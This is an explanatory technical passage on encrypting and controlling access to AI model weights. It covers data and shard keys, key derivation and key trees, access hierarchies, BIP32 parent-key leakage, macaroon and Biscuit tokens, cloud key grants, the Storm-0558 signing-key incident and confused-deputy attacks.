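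Shard keys are nevertheless more practical. If the developer later runs the model in 16 stages instead of eight, with stage keys it would have to either re-encrypt the checkpoint or give each machine a key that decrypts twice as much of the checkpoint as it needs. With shard keys, it can add a wrapping key for each stage, between the version key and the data keys, and regroup the shards by rewrapping 40 KiB of keys.

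The files have to be divided the same way the servers divide the model. If a shard contains the last layer of stage 2 and the first layer of stage 3, both machines need the shard and its key. Tensor parallelism, another common arrangement, splits every layer across the machines. In the same benchmark, two machines using it each read about half the weights, including part of every layer. If each shard holds complete layers, both machines need every key. To keep the keys separate, the developer would have to split each layer across files the same way it is split across machines.

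Zhu and colleagues use even smaller units, with 707 separately encrypted tensors in a model of 32 billion weights. Their format can also leave some tensors unencrypted, and encrypting only a tenth of them added about 5 percent to the time it took to save the file. They suggest encrypting only the parts that are proprietary or fine-tuned. This makes sense for a company that has adapted a few layers of a published model. But when a developer has trained its model from scratch, all the weights are proprietary, and a thief could read any tensor left unencrypted.

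### When two parties share a data key

The hierarchy seems to make it easy to give several parties separate access. Suppose the bank and the inference fleet each have their own wrapping key. The developer encrypts shard 17 once, then wraps its data key once under the bank's key and once under the fleet's. Each party adds 40 KiB of wrapped keys for the whole checkpoint, so five parties need 200 KiB of wrapped keys and share the same terabyte of ciphertext.

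However, both wrapped keys decrypt to the same 32-byte data key. The wrapping keys control how each party obtains the data key, but have no effect once a party has it. This limits the design in three ways.

If the data key turns up on a criminal forum, the developer can't tell from the key whether the bank or the fleet leaked it. The key service's logs may show many requests from both.

Each data key that the bank received also decrypts every other copy of the same ciphertext. Suppose the bank's contract ends, the developer disables the bank's wrapping key, and the bank deletes its shards. A dishonest employee who kept the 1,024 data keys, which fit in 32 KiB, could still decrypt shards stolen from the fleet's storage a year later.

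The developer also can't replace the bank's data keys without replacing everyone else's. To shut out that employee, it would have to re-encrypt the terabyte of weights and distribute it again to the fleet, the researchers' servers and the evaluator's test servers.

Deriving the data keys from another key instead of storing them would not help, because a ciphertext can be decrypted only with the data key that encrypted it. Google Cloud's advice against using one data key for two users' data applies to users with different data, and here the data is the same. If the developer wants separate data keys, it has to encrypt the checkpoint separately for each party and store each encrypted copy.

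Separate copies for all five parties would take 5 TB instead of 1 TB, before backups. The cloud provider has no use for a data key, so only the inference fleet, the researchers' servers, the evaluator's test servers and the bank need copies, which take 4 TB. The developer runs the first three itself and might reasonably let them share one copy, at the risk that a key leaked from the research servers would also open the fleet's files. The bank is outside the developer's control and should have its own copy, bringing the total to 2 TB. Storing that much costs very little compared with training the model. The work of preparing and checking an extra copy for every new version probably matters more than the storage cost.

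If the bank has its own separately encrypted copy, its keys can't decrypt the fleet's storage. When the contract ends, the developer can delete its copies of the bank's ciphertext without affecting anyone else. If the bank deletes its copies too, an employee who kept only the keys has nothing to decrypt. A leaked data key also points to the bank, since nobody else received it. But the underlying weights are the same, so a thief who gets both the bank's keys and its ciphertext gets the same model the fleet uses.

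## Deriving a separate key for each party and purpose

A key service can compute keys when it needs them instead of storing a wrapped copy of each one. It keeps one secret parent key and runs it, with a label, through a one-way function. The same parent and label always give the same key, so the service can recompute it at any time. Changing the label gives a key that looks unrelated to the first.

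### Two standard formulas

The two most common methods of key derivation use HMAC, a way of building a message authentication code from a hash function. HMAC takes a key and a message and returns a value of fixed length (32 bytes with SHA-256). Some access tokens are also built from a chain of HMAC computations.

Krawczyk and Eronen (2010), in *HMAC-based Extract-and-Expand Key Derivation Function (HKDF)*, divide the work into two steps, where ‖ means joining two strings end to end:

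Extract: PRK = HMAC(salt, input)

Expand: T(1) = HMAC(PRK, info ‖ 1), T(2) = HMAC(PRK, T(1) ‖ info ‖ 2), and so on

The extract step turns an unevenly random input into a uniform 32-byte key, the PRK. The salt is a random value that can be public, as long as an attacker can't choose it. The developer needs the extract step if the parent key comes from a Diffie–Hellman exchange, in which two computers agree on a secret over an open connection, because that secret is not uniformly random. If an HSM generated the parent key at random, the developer can skip this step and use the parent key as the PRK.

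HKDF's expand step produces the derived keys, using the "info" string as the label. It outputs 32-byte blocks, so one block is enough for one key. The step can output at most 255 blocks.

Suppose the outside evaluator starts work in March 2027 on version 3 of the trillion-weight model. The key service derives a key for the job:

K = HMAC(parent, "model A, version 3 | evaluator | testing | 2027-03" ‖ 1)

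This key goes to the developer's test servers, since the evaluator never needs to decrypt anything. It wraps the 1,024 data keys of version 3. In April the service changes the last part of the label, derives a new key, and wraps the data keys again, which rewrites 40 KiB.

Chen (2022), in *Recommendation for Key Derivation Using Pseudorandom Functions*, gives NIST's version. In its simplest form, called counter mode, each block of output is

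K(i) = PRF(parent, i ‖ Label ‖ 0x00 ‖ Context ‖ L)

PRF stands for pseudorandom function (explained below), which can be HMAC. The counter i starts at 1, and L is the length of the output in bits. The Label gives the purpose of the key, and the Context identifies whom it concerns. For the evaluator, the Label would be "testing" and the Context would contain the model, the party and the month. A zero byte separates the Label from the Context.

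Chen also allows CMAC, which uses AES instead of a hash function, but prefers HMAC in most cases. Someone who knows the parent key and can choose enough of the label may be able to force CMAC to output a key they picked in advance.

The two formulas take much the same information but arrange it differently, so they give different keys. Every program that derives keys for a checkpoint has to use the same formula.

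### What one derived key reveals about the others

If the evaluator's key leaks, the thief learns neither the parent key nor the keys that the service derived for other parties. This follows from the definition of a pseudorandom function, which Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali introduced in *How to Construct Random Functions* (1986). In their test, an attacker asks for the function's output on as many inputs as time allows, then picks a new input. The attacker receives the true output for that input and a random number, in random order, and has to say which is which. If the function is pseudorandom, no attacker with realistic computing power can do much better than guessing.

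A thief who collected a hundred customers' keys to the weights would still be unable to recognise the next customer's key, let alone compute it. Nobody has proved that HMAC has this property. The case for it rests on assumptions about the underlying hash function, and Krawczyk and Eronen warn that their analysis does not make any scheme absolutely secure.

The guarantee also depends on the parent key being secret and hard to guess. An attacker who has one derived key and knows its label can try possible parents until one produces that key. A random 32-byte parent has 2^256 possible values, too many to try. But if an engineer made the parent from a password with about a trillion (2^40) possible values, a computer that tests a billion per second would find it within 20 minutes. As Krawczyk and Eronen put it, HKDF can concentrate randomness but can't amplify it. Making the parent very long doesn't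 help much either. Chen points out that HMAC hashes any key longer than the hash function's input block before using it. With SHA-256, this reduces any parent longer than 64 bytes to 32 bytes.

Labels have to be unambiguous as well. If a program builds each label by writing the version number followed by the shard number, version 1, shard 17 and version 11, shard 7 both become "117". The two shards then get the same key, and a server authorized to read only one of them can decrypt both. The mistake causes no visible failure because each shard still decrypts correctly. To prevent it, the developer can give every field a fixed length or write each field's length in front of it. Chen requires an encoding in which no two sets of inputs produce the same string. HKDF doesn't specify a format for the info string, so the developer has to design one.

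The opposite mistake is easier to notice. If one program writes the month as "2027-3" and another as "2027-03", they derive different keys and decryption fails with an error. The error is useful when two parties disagree about something important, such as which version they are handling.

### Key trees

Labels alone make it awkward to grant access to many files at once. If the service derives each file's key directly from one parent key, a server that needs 768 of the 1,024 files has to receive 768 keys. The only way to send fewer keys is to send the parent key, which opens all 1,024 files.

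Goldreich and colleagues built their pseudorandom functions as trees, and the same structure solves this problem. It uses a function G that stretches a 32-byte key to 64 bytes. The lecture notes *Security of the GGM PRF, and Authentication* write this as G(s) = G0(s) ‖ G1(s), where G0 is the left half of the output and G1 is the right half. The developer applies G to the key at the root of the tree, uses the two halves as the keys of the two nodes below it, and repeats this at each new node. After ten levels there are 1,024 keys, one for each file. HMAC can serve as G, with "left" and "right" as labels.

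If the developer numbers the files from 0 to 1,023, each file's number in binary gives the path to its key. File 17 is 0000010001, so the path from the root goes left five times, right once, left three times and right once. Computing all 1,024 file keys takes about two thousand HMAC calculations, which take a few milliseconds.

A server that has a node's key can compute every key below that node and no others. Suppose a group of servers runs the first six of the model's eight pipeline stages and needs files 0 to 767. In binary, the numbers of files 0 to 511 begin with 0 and those of files 512 to 767 begin with 10, so each range lies below its own node. The group therefore needs two node keys, which take 64 bytes, instead of 768 file keys, which would take 24 KiB.

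The contiguous range that needs the most keys is files 1 to 1,022, which leaves out only the first and last file. In the left half of the tree, the server needs nine nodes, covering file 1, files 2 to 3, files 4 to 7, and so on up to files 256 to 511. The right half mirrors this and needs nine more. The total is 18 node keys, or 576 bytes.

| Files to open | Node keys needed |
|---|---|
| All 1,024 | 1 |
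| One pipeline stage, such as 128 to 255 | 1 |
| 0 to 767 | 2 |
| All except file 17 | 10 |
| 1 to 1,022 | 18 |
| Every second file | 512 |

As the last row shows, a tree saves nothing if the files are scattered, so the developer should number them in the order servers will need them. Each of the eight pipeline stages then has its own node, and the tree already has a node for each stage if the developer later runs the model in 16.

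A tree also reduces the load on the key service, because a server that runs one stage can request one node key and compute the other 128 itself. But the service loses some control, since it receives only one request for the stage and can't determine which files the server opened.

Encrypting the shards directly with the derived file keys is risky. A derived key stays the same as long as its parent and path do, so re-encrypting a changed file could repeat a nonce under the same key. It is safer to use the derived file keys only to wrap random data keys.

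The developer should use the keys at inner nodes only to derive other keys, a rule Chen sets for any hierarchy of derived keys. If the developer wants a key that wraps something for a whole stage, it can derive a separate key from that stage's node and give the new key its own label.

### When two groups share what is below them

In a tree, each node has only one parent, but two independent groups in an organisation may share some files. Suppose the developer's release team can open every model, the researchers can open a research model, the inference fleet can open the production model, and both the researchers and the fleet can open a small model for testing. The researchers and the fleet must both be able to derive the small model's key, but neither can be able to derive the other group's key.

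In *Cryptographic Solution to a Multilevel Security Problem*, Akl and Taylor (1983) proposed that each group in a hierarchy store one key and calculate the keys below it. This takes more computing time than giving each group a copy of every key below it, but people near the top don't have to store a large number of keys.

MacKinnon, Taylor and colleagues (1985), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Assigning Cryptographic Keys to Control Access*, restate the scheme. A central authority chooses a secret number K₀ and two large secret primes, and publishes the product of the primes, M. Each group i gets a public exponent tᵢ and a secret key:

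Kᵢ = K₀^tᵢ mod M

"Mod M" means dividing by M and keeping the remainder. If the exponent of group j divides the exponent of group i, group j can raise its own key to the power tᵢ/tⱼ and get Kᵢ. Computing Kⱼ from Kᵢ means extracting a root modulo M. Nobody knows how to do this efficiently without the two primes, and RSA relies on the same difficulty.

Poorly chosen exponents let two parties combine their keys to derive one that neither should have. Suppose the release team has exponent 1, the researchers 2, the fleet 3 and the small model 6. Both 2 and 3 divide 6, and neither divides the other, so the ranking is correct. But a researcher and a fleet engineer who share their keys can divide K₀³ by K₀² to get K₀, the release team's key, which opens every model. With toy numbers, let M be 33 and K₀ be 5. The researchers' key is 25, and the fleet's key is 125 mod 33, or 26. To divide by 25 modulo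 33, the two multiply by 4, because 4 × 25 leaves a remainder of 1. They compute 26 × 4 = 104, which leaves a remainder of 5, the value of K₀.

Akl and Taylor prevented this by giving each group its own prime and setting its exponent to the product of the primes of every other group that isn't below it. If the release team has the prime 2, the researchers 3, the fleet 5 and the small model 7, the exponents become 1, 10, 6 and 30. The researchers cube their key to open the small model, and the fleet raises its key to the fifth power. If they combine their keys, the lowest power of K₀ they can compute is K₀², because 2 is the largest number that divides both 10 and 6. No group has K₀² as its key, and they can't take its square root to get K₀, the release team's key.

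These exponents grow quickly. MacKinnon and colleagues estimated their length at 212 digits for 100 users with separate positions in the hierarchy, and 499 digits for 200. They shortened the numbers by dividing the hierarchy into chains of command and using powers of a single prime along each chain. For 127 users in layers that double in size, this reduced the length from about 285 digits to 210.

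For a developer with four groups, the size of the numbers is unimportant, but staff turnover is a problem. A researcher who leaves still knows K₀^10 and can use it to compute the small model's key. Every key is a power of the same K₀, so the straightforward remedy is to choose a new K₀ and secretly send new keys to all the groups, even those unconnected to the departure, such as the release team and the fleet. Adding people is also hard, and MacKinnon and colleagues could not easily see how to add a user "without a key change throughout most of the system".

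### Hash-based hierarchies

Atallah, Blanton and colleagues (2006), in *Dynamic and Efficient Key Management for Access Hierarchies*, replaced the large exponents with a pseudorandom function F, which can be HMAC. Each group i gets a random secret key kᵢ and a public label ℓᵢ. For every link from a group i to a group j directly below it, the authority publishes

yᵢⱼ = kⱼ ⊕ F(kᵢ, ℓⱼ)

The symbol ⊕ means bit-flipping, as in AES-GCM. The authority flips each bit of the lower group's key where the output of F has a 1. A researcher computes the same output, flips the same bits back and gets the small model's key. The fleet has its own published number for the same key. The published numbers look random to anyone without either group's key. The four links in the example take up 128 bytes in total.

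According to Atallah and colleagues, other researchers had shown a relatively large number of earlier schemes to be insecure, so a proof is useful here. They prove that if any set of groups can collude by pooling their keys to find one they aren't entitled to, those groups can also break F.

In the basic scheme, one key both opens a group's files and derives the keys of the groups below it. The extended version uses a separate key for each purpose, as Chen's rule later required. Each group has a long-term secret S and a public label, and computes two values from them: t, for deriving the lower groups' keys, and k, for opening files. Each link from a group to one below it contains an encrypted copy of the lower group's t and k, but not its S.

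This makes it much less work to remove someone's access. Suppose the developer gives each of 40 researchers a separate position, linked to the research group, and one of them leaves. The authority deletes her link and gives the research group and the small model new public labels. This changes both groups' t and k, and she can't compute the new values because she never had either group's S. The authority then publishes new numbers for the links into the two groups: 39 from the remaining researchers, one from the release team, and two into the small model. These 42 numbers total less than 4 KB. Nobody receives a new secret, because the remaining researchers can compute the new keys from the secrets they already have.

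If the researchers had shared one secret S instead, the developer would have had to give the other 39 a new one. In both cases it would also have had to rewrap or re-encrypt the files, because the old keys still decrypt the old ciphertext. Atallah and colleagues' claim that a departure requires no rekeying applies to the secrets people hold.

Deriving one group's key from another's takes one step for each level between them. For very deep hierarchies, Atallah and colleagues add shortcut links, which can reduce this to at most three steps in a tree, but a company with four groups does not need them.

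A developer whose servers can all reach a key service may not need this kind of hierarchy, because the service can check each request against its policy. The hierarchy is more useful where machines must derive keys without contacting the service, for example inside an isolated research network.

### A leaked parent exposes everything below it

One-way functions keep a leaked child key from exposing its parent, but anyone who has a parent key can compute the keys below it. Someone with the root of the key tree can compute the keys to all 1,024 files in a few milliseconds. The parent of the evaluator's key is enough to compute the bank's key as well, because the labels are not secret and are easy to guess.

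The thief can also compute keys that the developer hasn't used yet. If the parent leaks in March 2027, the thief can put "2027-10" in the label and get October's key seven months early. A stolen derivation parent is worse in this respect than a stolen wrapping key, because it yields its child keys directly, while someone with a wrapping key also needs the wrapped copies of the keys. In both cases the thief still needs the encrypted files.

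The developer can limit the damage from a leaked key by deriving a separate parent key for each version of the model, keeping the root key in an HSM, and giving other machines only the keys they need. If version 3's parent key leaks, version 4's keys remain safe, and the developer has to replace only version 3's parent key and the keys derived from it.

### How a child key can reveal its parent

Some derivation methods are reversible under certain conditions. The best-known example is in *Hierarchical Deterministic Wallets* (Wuille, 2012), a Bitcoin specification usually called BIP32, which derives families of public and private keys from one seed. A shop's web server, for instance, can create a new public key for each customer's payment without storing any private key that a thief could use to spend the money.

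Suppose the bank has 50 machines, each with its own private key, and a delivery server encrypts each machine's data keys under the matching public key. With BIP32's ordinary, "non-hardened" method, the delivery server can compute all 50 public keys from a single parent.

In this system a private key k is a large number, and the public key K is a point on a curve that anyone can compute from k but nobody can turn back into k. The parent also has a chain code c, 32 extra bytes that accompany both its private and its public key. The public key together with the chain code is called the extended public key. To derive child number i, the program computes

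I = HMAC-SHA512(c, K ‖ i)

It takes the left half of the result, I_L, and adds it to the parent's private key:

child = I_L + parent (mod n)

Here n is a fixed public number. The delivery server can't do this addition because it doesn't have the parent's private key, but it can do the equivalent calculation on public keys.

However, the extended public key contains everything needed to compute I_L. An attacker who has it and also steals one machine's private key can subtract:

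parent = child − I_L (mod n)

For example, let n be 101, the parent's private key 37 and I_L 80. The child's private key is 37 + 80 = 117, which is 16 mod 101. The attacker computes 16 − 80 = −64 and adds 101 to get 37, the parent's private key. The attacker can now derive the private keys of all 50 machines.

Both thefts are plausible. One of the bank's technicians could copy a private key from one machine, and the developer may not guard the extended public key closely because public keys are normally safe to publish. Wuille warns that extended public keys need more care for this reason. The attack also works from the private key of a grandchild or more distant descendant if every derivation step is non-hardened, with the thief repeating the subtraction at each level.

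Hardened derivation changes the input to the hash:

I = HMAC-SHA512(c, 0x00 ‖ parent ‖ i)

The calculation now needs the parent's private key, where the ordinary method needs only the public one, so the attacker can't compute I_L and subtract it. The delivery server can't compute the machines' public keys either, so someone with access to the parent's private key has to create each pair and send the server a list of the public keys. For 50 machines this is a small inconvenience, and the developer should probably accept it. Wuille's layout uses hardened derivation to separate accounts, so a leak in one can't endanger the rest.

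HKDF and NIST's formulas don't have this weakness because they use HMAC's output as the child key instead of adding it to the parent key.

### How two customers can open a period that neither paid for

Another failure affects keys meant to cover a range of time. Suppose the developer releases an updated model in each of six periods, encrypts each model under a different key, and sells access to consecutive periods.

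Two hash chains seem to be an efficient way to give a customer the keys for a range of periods. The developer picks a random starting value F₁ and computes F₂ by hashing F₁, F₃ by hashing F₂, and so on. Someone who has F₃ can compute every later value but no earlier one. A second chain runs backwards from a random B₆, so someone who has B₄ can compute B₃, B₂ and B₁ but not B₅. The key for each period is a hash of its forward and backward values together. To sell a range of any length, the developer hands over only two short values, which for periods 3 to 4 are F₃ and B₄. The customer can't compute keys for periods before 3 because they require earlier forward values, or for periods after 4 because they require later backward values.

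Now suppose one customer buys periods 1 to 2 and another buys periods 5 to 6.

| Who | Values received | Forward values they can compute | Backward values they can compute | Periods they can open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First customer | F₁, B₂ | F₁ to F₆ | B₁ and B₂ | 1 and 2 |
| Second customer | F₅, B₆ | F₅ and F₆ | B₁ to B₆ | 5 and 6 |
| Both together | F₁, B₂, F₅, B₆ | F₁ to F₆ | B₁ to B₆ | 1 to 6 |

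If the two customers exchange values, they can compute the keys for periods 3 and 4, which neither bought, without breaking the hash function. The developer sees no unusual requests. A single customer can also end up with the same four values, as when a bank buys periods 1 to 2, lets its contract lapse and returns for periods 5 to 6.

Atallah and colleagues combine keys in a similar way to limit how far up or down a hierarchy someone can read, and state that this works only if nobody colludes.

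A key tree avoids the problem. In a tree of eight periods, one customer can receive the key for the node above periods 1 and 2, and another the key for the node above periods 5 and 6. If they pool their keys, they can open those four periods and no others. The grants are somewhat larger, since a range within 1,024 periods can require up to 18 keys, while the chains need only two values. But 18 keys still take up less than a kilobyte, so there is little reason to use the chains when customers might cooperate.

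### What a label cannot restrict

If the developer avoids these mistakes, derivation can reliably limit a key to particular files, versions and periods. But the label is only an input to the key's computation, so anyone who has the resulting 32 bytes can decrypt any matching ciphertext, regardless of the party or purpose named in the label.

A key derived from a label containing "2027-03" still works after March 2027. If someone kept a copy of the data keys wrapped that month, the key will still unwrap them in 2030.

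Deriving a separate key for each purpose does not by itself restrict how a server uses the weights. The developer could derive one key labelled "run" and another labelled "fine-tune" for the same checkpoint. The two keys would look unrelated, but both would unwrap the same data keys, which decrypt the same weights. A server with the "run" key could still fine-tune the model, read its activations or copy the weights to another disk. To prevent this, the developer has to control the program that holds the key and the machine it runs on.

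## Issuing credentials that are limited and expire

A developer can limit a credential much more tightly than a decryption key, because a credential only lets its holder ask a service to act, and the service can check each request before acting.

Only machines that load the model need data keys, so the people who use those machines can work with credentials alone. For example, a tester from the outside evaluator can send a prompt and a credential to a gateway, a program between the users and the developer's test servers. The gateway checks the credential, passes the prompt to the model and returns the answer. After 30 days the gateway stops accepting the credential, and the tester holds no key that could decrypt a file.

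The machines also need credentials to request data keys from the key service. Expiry helps less with these credentials, because a machine can keep a data key after its credential expires. The developer should therefore give them only to machines it would trust with the weights.

### What a thief gains from a stolen credential

A bearer token works for anyone who has a copy of it. Web cookies and most API keys (passwords for programs) are bearer tokens. They are simple to use, but they are easy to steal because the holder sends the whole secret with every request, and any server or log file along the way may keep a copy. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how, in 2021, a hacking group known as Storm-0558 captured a token through an engineer's compromised laptop and replayed it to enter Microsoft's corporate network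 as that engineer.

A bound credential works only with a private key that never leaves its owner's machine. The owner signs each request with the key, and the service checks the signature, so a copy of the credential alone is useless. The Board recommends a standard for this called Demonstrating Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), which extends OAuth 2, a common system for access tokens. The Board also describes Amazon's request-signing method, which derives narrow signing keys from each user's secret and signs individual requests with them. A thief who intercepts a signed request can at most repeat the same action.

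A workload identity is a credential for a program. A service on each machine checks which program is requesting a credential, then gives it a certificate and a private key that last, for example, one hour. The program renews them automatically, so engineers don't have to put a permanent password in a configuration file.

| What the thief has | Bearer token valid for 30 days | Token bound to a private key in a security chip | One-hour workload certificate with its key in a file |
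|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the credential from a log | Full use from anywhere until day 30 | Nothing | Nothing, because the log lacks the private key |
| A copy of every file on the machine | Full use from anywhere until day 30 | Nothing | Full use for up to an hour |
| Control of the machine | Full use from anywhere until day 30 | Full use until the thief loses control | Full use until the thief loses control, and for up to an hour afterwards |
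| The issuer's signing key | Forged tokens with any scope | Forged tokens with any scope | Forged certificates with any scope |

A developer can combine the last two types by keeping the private key for a one-hour certificate in a security chip. This is probably the best choice for inference servers, which can renew a certificate every hour without inconveniencing anyone. No type of credential helps much if an attacker has the issuer's signing key.

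### Building the evaluator's token

The evaluator may want to give a subcontractor part of its access. With an ordinary token, the evaluator would have to ask the developer for a second one or hand over its own. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token to which any holder can add further restrictions, called caveats, without contacting the issuer.

Suppose the evaluator's 30 days begin on 1 March 2027. The developer picks a random root key K, stores it in the test gateway, and writes a token that consists of a public identifier, "evaluator-17", and four caveats:

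1. model = A, version = 3
2. operation = prompt, probabilities or fine-tune
3. enclave measurement = 9f3c…
4. time is before 00:00 UTC on 31 March 2027

It then computes a chain of message authentication codes, using each result as the key for the next step:

T₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

T₁ = HMAC(T₀, caveat 1)

T₂ = HMAC(T₁, caveat 2)

T₃ = HMAC(T₂, caveat 3)

T₄ = HMAC(T₃, caveat 4)

The evaluator receives the identifier, the four caveats and T₄, which serves as the token's signature. The developer keeps K secret and discards T₀ to T₃.

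When a request arrives, the gateway looks up K by the identifier, repeats the five computations and compares the result with T₄. If they match, it checks every caveat against the request. For caveat 3, it needs the measurement from an attestation signed by the test server's hardware, since a caller could claim any measurement. It also has to refuse a token with a caveat it can't interpret, because ignoring the caveat would remove the restriction.

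Now suppose the evaluator hires a chemistry firm to write prompts until 12 March. It adds two caveats to its own token:

5. operation = prompt
6. time is before 00:00 UTC on 13 March 2027

The evaluator computes T₅ = HMAC(T₄, caveat 5) and T₆ = HMAC(T₅, caveat 6), and gives the firm the identifier, all six caveats and T₆. The developer doesn't have to do anything. The gateway can check the new token because it can compute the whole chain from K.

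The firm can add a seventh caveat in the same way, using T₆ as the key. But it can't remove caveat 6, because the shorter token would need the signature T₅. The evaluator used T₅ as the key when it computed T₆, and nobody knows how to work out HMAC's key from its output. If the firm changes the date in caveat 6, the gateway computes a different signature and refuses the token. If the firm adds a caveat with a later date, the earlier date still applies, because every caveat has to be true. Madden (2024) describes a version of macaroons for OAuth in which the earliest expiry time always applies.

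The evaluator must not give the firm T₄ as well, since anyone with T₄ has the evaluator's full access.

Checking these tokens takes little computing time. Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for one HMAC on a server, so the seven steps needed to check the firm's token would take about 20 microseconds.

The gateway's copy of K is the main weakness. Anyone who steals it can write a token with the same identifier and no caveats. If 50 gateways have to check the evaluator's token, the developer has to protect K in 50 places or send every check to one central service. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that this is an important disadvantage compared with public-key credentials.

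*Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) points out that macaroons are also bearer tokens. The developer could add a caveat requiring the evaluator to sign each request with a private key. But every caveat has to be true, so the chemistry firm would then need the evaluator's signature on each of its own requests too. A more convenient defence is for the evaluator to keep its original token on a secure machine and, just before sending each copy, add a caveat that makes the copy expire within a few seconds.

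A caveat can also require proof from a third party. Suppose the evaluator wants its token to work only for its current staff. It picks a random key R and adds a caveat containing two encrypted copies of R. Its login service can decrypt one copy, and the gateway can decrypt the other using T₄. When a tester logs in, the login service issues a second macaroon, with a chain that starts from R and an expiry time of, say, five minutes later. The tester sends both macaroons to the gateway, which decrypts R and uses it to check the second one. The gateway doesn't need to contact the login service or learn the tester's name.

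### Tokens that any server can check

Biscuit, an open-source project at the Eclipse Foundation, replaces the secret root key with a public and private key pair. According to the foundation's *Biscuit authentication and authorization token*, any server that has the public root key can check a token, and holders can still restrict tokens offline. A thief who breaks into one of the 50 gateways finds only the public key, which can't create tokens.

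A Biscuit token is a chain of signed blocks. The developer writes the evaluator's rights in the first block and signs that block and a new public key with the private root key. The evaluator receives the token and the matching private key. To restrict the token, the evaluator writes a second block, generates another key pair, and uses the private key it received to sign the block and the public key from that pair. It gives the chemistry firm the restricted token and the private key from the new pair, but keeps the earlier private key. If the firm removes the second block, it can't use the remaining token, because it would have to prove that it has the key the evaluator kept.

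Holders can write anything in a later block, so the firm might add a line claiming access to version 4. The line won't give it that access, because the gateway grants access based only on the first block and facts about the request.

Hackage's *biscuit-haskell-0.2.1.0* explains that a holder can also seal a Biscuit so that nobody can add more blocks. Sealing prevents the firm from making narrower tokens, but the firm can still give its own token to somebody else.

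These tokens are larger and slower than macaroons. In the project's example, a token listing four rights takes up 249 bytes, and adding one restriction increases it to 385. That is negligible next to a prompt of several pages. Speed was a stronger objection when Birgisson and colleagues wrote, because generating a pair of RSA keys took them 54 milliseconds. Biscuit uses elliptic-curve signatures, whose keys are much faster to generate. Biscuit is therefore probably the safer choice for a developer with many gateways. Macaroons suit a single service that creates and checks all its own tokens.

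### Grants from a cloud key service

The bank's machines need data keys, so their credential has to work with a key service. In Amazon's key service, for example, a grant lets a particular identity use one wrapping key for listed operations, such as decryption.

The developer can narrow a grant with an encryption context, a set of public labels that the service authenticates together with the wrapped key. Suppose the developer wraps the bank's data keys with the context "model = A, version = 3, party = bank", and the fleet's with "party = fleet". It then issues a grant that lets the bank's machines decrypt only when the context includes "party = bank". If a dishonest employee submits one of the fleet's wrapped keys with the bank's label, decryption fails because the label doesn't match the key. If the employee submits it with the fleet's label, the service refuses because the grant doesn't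 cover that label.

An Amazon grant has no expiry date, so the developer has to schedule its removal when the bank's contract ends. An administrator who can rewrite the key's policy can also bypass the grant.

| | Macaroon | Biscuit | Amazon key-service grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can check it | Services with the secret root key | Anyone with the public root key | The key service |
| Who can narrow it for somebody else | Any holder, offline | Any holder, offline, unless it is sealed | Anyone with permission to create grants |
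| How it ends | An expiry caveat | An expiry check | Someone retires or revokes it |

### A valid signature with the wrong scope

Scopes protect nothing if a service doesn't check them. Storm-0558, a group that the Cyber Safety Review Board links to the Chinese government, obtained a private key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. In May and June 2023, the group used tokens forged with that key to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

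The consumer key should not have worked for government departments, which had enterprise accounts with separate signing keys. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why it did. In September 2018, the company began publishing both sets of public keys in one place, for the convenience of applications that served both kinds of customer. It updated its documentation to say which keys applied to which accounts. But its software library checked only whether a signature was valid, so programmers had to add their own check that the key was the right kind. Microsoft's mail system switched to the shared list in 2022. Its programmers assumed that the library checked everything, so they didn't add the check for the kind of key.

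The Cyber Safety Review Board blames Microsoft more than it blames those programmers, because Microsoft had not updated its libraries to distinguish the two kinds of key. It also found that the 2016 key should have been retired by then. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021, but stopped replacing consumer keys that year after its manual replacement process contributed to a major outage. No automatic alert warned staff that old keys were still active.

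Expiry dates on the tokens gave no protection, because an attacker with the signing key can issue tokens with any date. Nobody has established how the group got the key. In September 2023 Microsoft wrote that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. In March 2024 it added that it had never found a crash dump containing the key.

Suppose an AI developer uses one signing key to issue tokens for outside evaluators and another to issue tokens for its inference fleet, and all its services download both public keys from one list. If the key service checks only that a token was signed by some key on the list, a thief who has the key that signs evaluators' tokens can forge a fleet token and use it to obtain the fleet's data keys.

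The Board recommends using one library for all services, so that every service performs the same complete check. Microsoft has since changed its libraries to check the scope of keys automatically. The Board also recommends using a separate signing key for each customer where possible, and replacing keys automatically, for example every month. An issuer can also record each token in a database when issuing it and look it up when somebody uses it. Google does this as much as it can, according to the Board. A forged token then fails even if its signature is valid, because the database has no record of it. The extra database query for each check matters little for an evaluator's 30-day project.

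Macaroons can limit the harm when programmers forget to check which service a token was issued for. If each service has its own root key, the key service will reject a token issued for the test gateway because the signature won't match.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when a less privileged caller can get it to do something the caller has no right to do. The name comes from a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy about a compiler (a program that translates code) on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a folder that contained the billing records. A user who had no access to those records ran it with instructions to save some output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

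The test gateway could become a confused deputy too. Suppose it serves several evaluators, so the key service allows it to load versions 3 and 4. A tester with rights only to version 3 submits a job with "version 4" in its settings. If the gateway checks only that the tester's token is genuine, it will request version 4 from the key service under its own credential. The key service approves the request because the gateway is allowed to load version 4. No one has stolen a key or forged a token, and the key service's log shows an ordinary request from the gateway.

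To prevent this, the gateway can forward the tester's token with its request, so that the key service releases a key only if both the token and the gateway's own credential allow it. This is easier with a Biscuit than with a macaroon, because the key service can check a Biscuit with only a public key. If the developer relies on an encryption context instead, the gateway has to copy the version and party from the token it has checked, rather than from the job's settings, where the caller could enter whatever values would get the job approved.

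Birgisson and colleagues describe a related attack on third-party caveats. Suppose a tester falls for a phishing message and sends a fake gateway his proof of login. The gateway's operator could attach this proof to another macaroon with the same caveat and impersonate the tester. They prevent this by having the tester's software hash the proof's signature together with the main token's signature before sending the proof, which makes it useless with any other token.

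### Scopes for activations and output probabilities

A credential limited only to a model version and an operation is too loose when it gives access to the model's internal values, such as output probabilities. The evaluator can reasonably ask for some of these probabilities, but with enough of them it could reconstruct the model's last layer, so the developer also has to limit how many the credential allows.

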